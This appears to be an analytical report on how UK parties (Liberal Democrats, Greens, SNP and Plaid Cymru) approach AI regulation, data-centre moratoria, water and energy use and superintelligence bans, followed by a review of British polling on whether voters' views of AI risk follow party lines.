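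Two months later, the United States temporarily restricted foreign access to new models, which provided better evidence on that point. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that the limits covered OpenAI's GPT 5.6 as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that they were apparently imposed at the White House's sole discretion.

The party's main remedy was to buy British. Officials awarding digital contracts would give more weight to "social value", which could help domestic firms, while keeping to international procurement rules. This might move sensitive records into data centres that Britain controls, but it would not produce a British rival to GPT or Claude, because a government can only buy products that already exist. Labour was moving in the same direction. In the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*,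 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies.

The plan would also give every adult a £10,000 grant for training. It would require AI companies to get creators' consent before using their work, and to pay them for it.

### Davey's new Magna Carta

Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, has concentrated on the political power of technology companies. Before Labour signed its technology deal with the United States in 2025, he demanded a binding parliamentary vote on it. The Liberal Democrats' *Ed Davey calls for vote in Parliament on US-UK tech deal* set conditions on children's online safety and the taxation of technology giants, but not on the testing of frontier models.

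His "new Magna Carta" is a proposed written constitution, which he presented to his party's conference in March 2026 mainly as a defence against Nigel Farage. The constitution would protect the rule of law, trial by jury and free health care, and introduce proportional representation, according to the Liberal Democrats' *A new Magna Carta to save our country from Farage*. In July he extended the argument to technology, saying that the original Magna Carta had restrained a tyrant king and that the challenge now was "reining in the power of tech tyrants".

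Will Moy's chapter on AI in *Policy Landscape 2026* lists the proposal among the parties' positions on AI. But Davey did not mention AI in the July speech, which the Liberal Democrats published in full as *Ed Davey at the IfG* (2026). His example was Elon Musk, whose social media platform can promote the politicians Musk favours. Davey admitted that he had no easy answer to this and expected "tough new rules" to be necessary. A constitution could protect citizens' rights against a government that used AI to watch them, but Parliament would still need to pass an ordinary law to make a developer test a model.

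### Binding duties, but no party policy for a ban

The April plan outlined such a law. A single AI regulator would enforce a statutory code of ethics, and companies would have to build in testing for safety and bias "by design rather than voluntary". These binding duties would presumably apply to frontier developers too, but the party has not explained which tests companies would have to run or whether the regulator could stop a release.

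At their autumn conference, Liberal Democrat members passed *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a motion moved by Collins. Most of it concerned research funding, skills and help for British start-ups. The first draft would also have widened AISI's work to include ethics, so that AI systems did not "entrench existing inequalities". Lord Clement-Jones, the party's science spokesman in the Lords, persuaded members to replace that passage with a call for AISI to cover frontier systems that could materially endanger national security, cause catastrophic harm, or significantly harm individuals or groups.

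AISI already studies the first two. The third could bring more change, because Clement-Jones included "rights-infringing outcomes", which might bring back the work on bias that Peter Kyle ruled out in 2025. But the motion gives AISI no right to demand a model from a company that refuses, although Clement-Jones had complained in January that the institute had only advisory powers.

Clement-Jones made that complaint during the Lords debate on a moratorium, where he went much further than his party has. He argued in *Superintelligent AI* (Clement-Jones, 2026) that Labour ministers' wish to regulate how people use AI assumes that people remain in charge of it, and that regulators could not control a system that had become more intelligent than them in every field. His colleague Martin Wrigley's objection to regulating the wheel instead of the car holds for a tool that does what its owner wants,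 but Clement-Jones was worried about one that does not.

Clement-Jones has joined an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a precedent and said every country had signed it within two years. In fact, the treaty took effect in 1989 but was not ratified by every country until 2009. He was right that governments can agree quickly on a shared threat, even during the Cold War. However, manufacturers were already developing substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence would have no comparable substitute.

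The motion does not propose a moratorium, and the party has not adopted one as policy. Liberal Democrats who want a ban, including those who signed September's letter to Burnham supporting Alex Sobel's bill, go further than their party's policy.

### Polanski's call for a pause

On 28 August 2026 Zack Polanski, leader of the Green Party of England and Wales, visited the site of a proposed data centre in East London and told the BBC that the country needed to "slam the brakes". Barber's *Greens call for pause on new data centre approvals* reports that he wanted a moratorium on approvals for all but small centres serving local communities. Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres* (2026) describes a pause on construction. Under a pause on approvals alone, developers who already had planning permission could keep building.

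Polanski said his most urgent concern was water. Most of England was in drought, and the government had classed data centres as critical infrastructure, alongside hospitals and water supplies. He argued that this could give data centres priority over households in a shortage. He also feared higher energy bills, and said ministers were "riding roughshod over local communities" by speeding up planning decisions.

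His claim about priority for water is overstated. O'Brien, in *Green Party calls for data centre moratorium across the UK*, found that it "doesn't quite pass the sniff test". The designation gives data centres government help during emergencies such as cyber-attacks, and ministers denied that it gave them automatic priority for water. AI Growth Zones do get preferential access to the electricity grid, but under a separate policy.

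Polanski's claims about planning were better supported. Ministers had overruled Buckinghamshire Council to approve a very large data centre on protected land. In January 2026, facing a legal challenge, they accepted that they had made a "serious logical error" and that the approval should be quashed, according to Leigh Day, the challengers' law firm.

The government replied that a pause would send investment and jobs abroad and leave Britain dependent on overseas computing, which would be "a disaster for jobs and national security". The argument about jobs is weaker, since the official figures for the North East growth zone implied few permanent jobs. The argument about dependence is better, although an American-owned centre in Essex reduces Britain's dependence less than a British-owned one would. Fuse Energy's *UK Prime Minister rejects data centre moratorium* reports that Burnham also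 rejected the idea when it came from his own party. The Labour MP Ian Lavery had reportedly suggested a moratorium until regulation improved.

Ministers added that developers would not get a "blank cheque" and must plan to use clean power and use water responsibly. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove replied that the government and councils could already insist on this. In *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call to “put the brakes”* (Hegarty, 2026), she said they should approve a very large centre only if its developer also built enough renewable energy and storage to power it. This condition would meet much of Polanski's concern about energy without stopping every large project, but ministers had still not published their promised national planning policy for data centres.

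### How much water and power data centres use

Nobody has complete figures on data centres in Britain. Estimates of their number range from 477 to more than 500, with at least another 183 expected. O'Brien cites an analysis for the Environment Agency that put the water use of 200 centres in England at 1,125 million litres a year, less than 1% of what businesses and other non-household customers use.

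The Greens used a much more alarming figure. According to w.media's *The Green party calls for tighter rules on UK data centers* (2026), some large facilities can consume 1.5 million litres of water a day. Two centres running at that rate all year would use almost as much as the agency's estimate for all 200, probably because most existing centres are far smaller or more water-efficient than the ones the Greens have in mind. In a survey of 73 English sites by techUK, an industry body, 51% used cooling systems that need no water.

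Pressure on local water supplies can also be greater than the national total suggests. Of the 50 data centres that used the most water, 38 were in the South East, where data centres' estimated consumption rose by 170% between 2021 and 2025. They use the most water in hot weather, when rivers and reservoirs are often low. Some water companies have already turned data centres away.

Electricity is a bigger national problem. Buziuk's *Greening AI* reports that data centres use about 2.5% of Britain's supply and that the Commons Library expected their consumption to quadruple by 2030. That would be about a tenth of the electricity Britain uses today. LabourList's *AI regulation is key to Labour’s climate credibility* (2026) reports the energy regulator's warning that proposed AI data centres could need more power than Britain's current peak demand, though many of the proposals are probably speculative.

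The Greens also want data centres to publish audited figures for their water and electricity use every year. This is their best-supported demand, because the Environment Agency has struggled to get the data it needs to predict how much water new centres will use.

### Catastrophic risk in Green politics

The Greens' policy on AI began with concerns about jobs and creative ownership. Their conference adopted the policy in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Jack Lenox, a Lancaster councillor who had helped to write it, spoke of an "alarming impact on jobs and livelihoods" and of the threat to people's ownership of their creative work, according to North Lancashire Green Party's *Councillor Jack Lenox's AI motion passes at Green Party Conference* (2023).

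Green MPs have taken up both environmental and catastrophic concerns about AI. All four elected in 2024 signed ControlAI's statement, which mentions extinction. At the end of August 2026, the party's five MPs signed a Commons motion, tabled by the Labour MP Burgon (2026), for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Its grounds were climate, water, energy and cost. Eleven of its 20 signatories were Labour, and by early September no Liberal Democrat, SNP or Plaid Cymru MP had signed.

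In September the Greens announced a five-point plan to curb the power of big technology companies, after people in the industry warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The plan included a global body to oversee and regulate AI development, and a legal ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. A source told Sky News that the party hoped stronger language would make the government "recognise the urgency of the situation" (carried by Radio Royal as *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after existential warnings*).

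The proposals to renounce autonomous weapons and to create a worldwide regulator address different dangers. An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people even when it works as designed. Britain does not have such weapons and could renounce them on its own. A worldwide regulator would be much harder to create, but it could deal with loss of control over AI in the countries where companies train frontier models. It would also go further than Burnham's proposed compact if it could make rules for developers as well as set standards.

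Catastrophic risk is therefore a recent concern in Green politics. In January, Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and Polanski's August campaign was about water, bills and planning.

### What a British pause could not do

Limits on data centres could slow AI in Britain without making frontier models any safer. The United States has most of the world's data centre capacity and most of the leading developers. If Britain stopped building data centres, those companies could train the same models at the same speed and sell them to British customers. A model that helped a criminal attack a British hospital would be just as dangerous if it ran in the United States.

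The burden would fall on people who need computing power in Britain, including university researchers, start-ups and organisations that cannot send their data abroad. Some of them study AI safety. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, Tone Langengen of the Tony Blair Institute told MPs that Britain should compete even for commercial data centres that could be built elsewhere, partly because some companies want the security of keeping their computing onshore.

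The Greens could reply that the pause is meant to protect rivers, bills and local democracy, and that a worldwide regulator is their answer to loss of control. This is a good defence on water, since a data centre in Texas does not draw water from a reservoir in Kent. It is less convincing on climate, because the emissions may move abroad with the data centre. The party also wants more domestic investment in AI infrastructure. It can reconcile this with a pause only by exempting some centres, and Polanski has asked for criteria to separate those vital to security or public services from those that "simply serve private tech companies".

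A more ambitious defence is that opposition to data centres gives the public some power over AI companies. *The AI Factions* (Gage), a guide to American AI politics, describes campaigners who hope that slowing construction will lead to wider rules, though some of their allies think data centres are the wrong issue to campaign on. In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a pause on building new data centres to give Congress time to write safety laws (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Such a pause could directly affect the training of frontier models. In July, New Zealand's Greens asked for a one-year pause on consents for new AI data centres (Swarbrick, 2026, *Call for one-year pause on consenting new AI data centres*).

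If enough countries acted together, developers would have fewer places to build. Britain alone has little leverage, because its ministers want the investment more than the largest American companies need British sites. A pause might still push ministers to make concessions on planning or safety, but developers could wait it out.

### How the two parties' fears compare

| Fear | Liberal Democrats | Greens |
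|---|---|---|
| Foreign corporate power | Their main theme; more public contracts for British firms | Public control and more domestic investment |
| Environmental cost | Data centres must fit the 2050 net-zero target; no pause | Their main campaign; a pause on most new centres |
| Lost work | Training grants and AI skills in the curriculum | Protection for workers; a concern since 2023 |
| Loss of control | AISI to cover catastrophic harm; a regulator with a statutory code | A worldwide body to regulate AI development |

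The Liberal Democrats want Britain to build more of its own AI and plan data centres well. Their conference called for independent assessments of demand and for waste heat to warm nearby homes. The Greens are more doubtful that the public needs most of the new centres. One exception to this division is a Liberal Democrat councillor who started a petition in August to stop data centres outside the growth zones.

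### The SNP and Plaid Cymru

All of Plaid Cymru's MPs and more than half of the SNP's have signed ControlAI's statement, and Plaid's Ben Lake also wants a global ban on superintelligence. The SNP's clearest dispute over AI is about land and electricity. Scotland controls its own planning system, and by August 2026 the SNP government was considering a moratorium on data centres. According to the Scottish Green motion *Recognising Concerns Over Hyperscale Data Centre Plans* (Burgess, 2026), the data centres proposed in Scotland could need at least 6,000 megawatts. The motion nevertheless welcomed Edinburgh University's 39-megawatt supercomputer.

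## Whether voters' views of AI risk follow party lines

British voters disagree less about regulating AI than their parties do. About seven in ten people on both the left and the right say laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Views of particular uses, such as facial recognition in policing, depend more on people's political values. Pollsters have published much less on whether fear of an AI catastrophe varies by party. There is little sign that many people base their vote on AI.

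### Left, right and the uses of AI

The most careful British evidence is about political values rather than party. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, measures those values on two scales, each based on whether people agree or disagree with a set of statements. The left-right scale covers inequality, redistribution and big business. The libertarian-authoritarian scale covers crime, obedience and traditional values, so a "libertarian" here is a social liberal, who may not object to regulating companies. The chapter compares the third of respondents at each end of each scale, about 1,080 people per group.

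Respondents rated how beneficial and how worrying they found eight uses of AI. Each use's score is its benefit rating minus its worry rating, so scores could range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means that benefits outweighed concerns. The table gives five of the eight uses.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
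| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Deciding who can claim welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The right was more positive than the left about every use of AI except driverless cars. The gaps were widest for policing and welfare, which the left and right argued about long before AI. Both sides saw similar benefits, so the gaps came mostly from differences in worry. For example, 23% of the left and 8% of the right feared discrimination in welfare decisions. The left was also more worried about job losses for every use where respondents could choose that answer.

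Large language models are the closest of the eight uses to frontier AI, and people on the left and right barely differed in their views of them. But the researchers did not ask about biological weapons or loss of control, so their results are only indirect evidence of how voters view the risks that Sunak and Burnham warned about.

The researchers measured support for regulation by asking people what would make them "more comfortable" with AI and letting them choose several answers from a list. Among people on the left, 76% chose laws banning some uses and guiding the rest, as did 70% on the right, 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. Approval by a government regulator was chosen by 58% of the left and 55% of the right. Most of these differences were small but remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills.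 Support for regulation was more closely related to income and digital skills than to politics.

A person who finds laws reassuring may still oppose a particular bill. The groups also do not match the parties, because some people with left-wing economic views vote Conservative or Reform.

### Fear of catastrophe

In a December 2025 survey of 1,287 UK adults, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. YouGov's question mentioned this threat explicitly, and respondents may have had in mind something much less severe than extinction.

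Far fewer people mention AI when they have to think of the dangers themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked respondents to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It estimated that 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

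YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three top threats to human survival from a list. The share who picked AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023, amid that year's warnings about extinction (*There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival*, 2023). Nuclear war was still well ahead in 2023, at 55%.

Voters who tell pollsters that AI is dangerous may be thinking of losing their jobs rather than superintelligence. During the Bletchley summit, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that when AI came up, 50% of people thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and 18% of humanity's survival. In April 2026, 69% of the 2,000 people surveyed for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) were worried about the economic effects of AI job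 losses.

### Use, trust and tax by party

Labour supporters are more likely to use tools such as ChatGPT than supporters of any other major party, according to a mid-2026 Freshwater Strategy poll in City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. Two-thirds of all voters had used such tools, as had 82% of those under 35. Frequent users were more optimistic about AI. Age or occupation could explain both Labour support and comfort with AI, so the poll does not show that supporting Labour makes people comfortable with it.

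More in Common's *Britons' attitudes towards technology* similarly found that Labour voters trusted institutions the most to introduce new technology and Reform voters the least. Most Britons thought technology was changing too fast, and Conservative and Reform voters were especially likely to think so. The research group's summary gives no party percentages or sample size, so it is unclear how large these gaps are.

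This is compatible with Sippy and colleagues' finding that the right was more positive about AI, because they asked about specific uses, whereas More in Common asked about the pace of change and who should manage it. A Reform voter can want the police to have facial recognition and still distrust the officials and companies behind new technology.

More in Common also sorts the public into seven groups by their attitudes. Progressive Activists, who are nearly as likely to vote Green as Labour, have little trust in how government and big business use technology. So do Dissenting Disruptors, the core of Reform's support. Established Liberals, who lean towards Labour, want technology to spread as fast as possible. Distrust is therefore strong towards both ends of the party spectrum, a pattern that would not show up if voters were only divided into left and right.

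Voters differ most clearly by party on whether to tax AI. In 2026, YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* reported that 47% of people supported a tax on work done by AI instead of humans, and 20% opposed it. Between 55% and 58% of those who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green in 2024 were in favour, compared with 38% of Conservative voters. Among Reform voters, 34% were in favour and 31% were opposed. This divide resembles older arguments about taxing business, and is weak evidence of how each party's voters see the dangers of frontier models.

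### Whether AI drove voters from Labour

The research group Diffusion makes a much stronger claim about party politics in *What the UK public thinks about AI* (2026), arguing that anxiety about AI "is reshaping the electoral map". It says worried Labour voters move to the Greens if they still trust the state to act, and to Reform if they do not.

YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025, including extra samples of ethnic minority voters and people in marginal seats. After weighting, the effective sample was 2,774. People who had voted Labour in 2024 but no longer intended to were markedly more worried about AI than those who still intended to. This correlation could arise in at least three ways without AI causing anyone to leave Labour.

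Worry about AI and leaving Labour may have a common cause. For example, someone who has lost faith in politicians because of rising bills might leave Labour and also expect AI to make the rich richer. Party loyalty could also shape views of AI, because loyal Labour voters may adopt the optimism of Labour ministers, while people who have already left the party have less reason to. Finally, women were more worried about AI than men, and Labour's support had fallen by 21 points among women and 12 among men, so part of the link between worry and switching could reflect other reasons women had for leaving.

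The evidence that trust determines the destination is weaker still. Diffusion compares Reform's gains in four places with the share of people who had no trust at all in the government to control AI:

| Place | No trust at all | Reform's gain since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | 64% | 11 points |
| North East | 62% | 14 points |
| Scotland | 51% | 21 points |
| London | 34% | 7 points |

London fits the theory, but among the other three places, Reform gained most where distrust was lowest. In the East Midlands, the most distrustful of the four, the Greens gained as much as Reform. Four places are too few to settle the question, and a national survey of this size includes only a few hundred people in most regions.

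Diffusion also divides the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the group it calls Alarmed Populists, 28% intended to vote Green and 25% Reform. On its theory they should be moving mainly to Reform, because only 3% of them trust the government to control the technology. The Disengaged Traditionalists fit the theory best, since they distrust the state and favour Reform. But two-thirds of them are over 55 and fewer than a third have ever used AI, so their age or their views on other subjects could explain their votes just as well.

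Diffusion accepts that AI is not the only cause of the switching. A single survey in which people recall their 2024 vote cannot show that AI is a cause at all. Researchers would need to interview the same people several times and check whether those who were worried about AI at the start were more likely to leave Labour later than less worried people with similar ages, finances and opinions on immigration and government.

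### Being worried and voting on it

Most British polling on AI measures concern, meaning how much the issue worries people, and concern is high. But elections depend more on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, including when they choose a party.

The best figures on how highly people rank AI as an issue come from Diffusion's own survey, and they count against its theory. Asked which issues mattered most, 29% of people named the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the NHS and 11% jobs. A low single-digit percentage named AI, although 69% of the same sample were concerned about its future.

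Official figures show a similar order of priorities. In June 2026, 88% of adults told the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) that the cost of living was an important issue facing the country, followed by the NHS at 78% and the economy at 70%.

Diffusion replies that AI affects people through the issues they do name, for instance when software sets an insurance premium or rejects a job application. That is a fair point, but a voter angry about being out of work is voting on jobs, and a party could win that vote with a policy unrelated to AI.

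An American poll shows that voters can worry about AI without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Almost everyone who expected extinction ranked other issues higher, perhaps because they doubted that any politician could prevent it or had more immediate problems.

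How much AI matters to voters can change quickly, and these surveys were too early to capture the effect of the autumn's events. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern. Burnham warned of a "tipping point" two months later.

### What voters want and what parties offer

In Diffusion's survey, 85% of people said Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe, and 10% preferred voluntary guidelines for the industry. Asked to choose between two statements, 78% wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, while 10% would trust companies to manage safety voluntarily. Three in five Britons "aren't fans" of the big AI firms, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026).

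On these figures, the public is closer to the regulator proposed by Byrne's committee than to the government's reliance on consent. Labour's unfulfilled pledge of binding rules matched public opinion. The Liberal Democrats and Greens offer more regulation. The mismatch between voters and parties is probably greatest on the right, where most voters find AI laws reassuring but Badenoch warns against overregulation and Reform has no stated position on frontier developers. Both parties can tolerate that mismatch more easily because few voters see AI as a priority.

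The support may also be weaker than it looks. Nobody in Diffusion's survey had to weigh stronger powers against losing access to the best models, which is what Reynolds fears. Some people might change their minds if that seemed a real possibility, and a poll that presented his argument fairly would better test the government's position.

Four in five people also distrusted the government's ability to control AI, and 54% had no opinion of AISI. Independent regulators were the most popular institution Diffusion tested. This gives ministers a political reason to make any new regulator independent, though people were judging regulators in general and might think less of one that failed to control AI.

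### How a party divide could form

Labour and Conservative voters disagree about some catastrophic risks much more than others. In YouGov's *Human extinction 2022*, a January 2022 survey of 1,747 adults, 61% of Labour voters and 30% of Conservative voters picked climate change as a likely cause of human extinction. For nuclear war, the figures were 47% and 44%. The parties' long argument over climate policy is a plausible reason for the wider gap on climate change, and a similar argument over AI could divide their voters too.

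Concern about AI risk may already have split along political lines in the United States. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

In Britain, Diffusion found that changing a few words in a question could create or remove a gap between the parties' voters. It randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about how important it is for Britain to develop its own AI. The table shows how many answered "extremely" or "very" important, by voting intention.

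| Version of the question | Labour | Conservative | Reform | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other country mentioned | 65% | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| "Rather than relying on technologies from the United States" | 71% | 69% | 57% | 57% |
| "Before China does" | 69% | 63% | 69% | 34% |

Reform and Green voters gave the same answer when the question presented the alternative as dependence on America, but were 35 points apart when it described a race with China. Only about 150 Green supporters saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance. The question was about building AI rather than making it safe. Even so, a prime minister who wanted support from both groups would do better to talk about American companies than about beating China.
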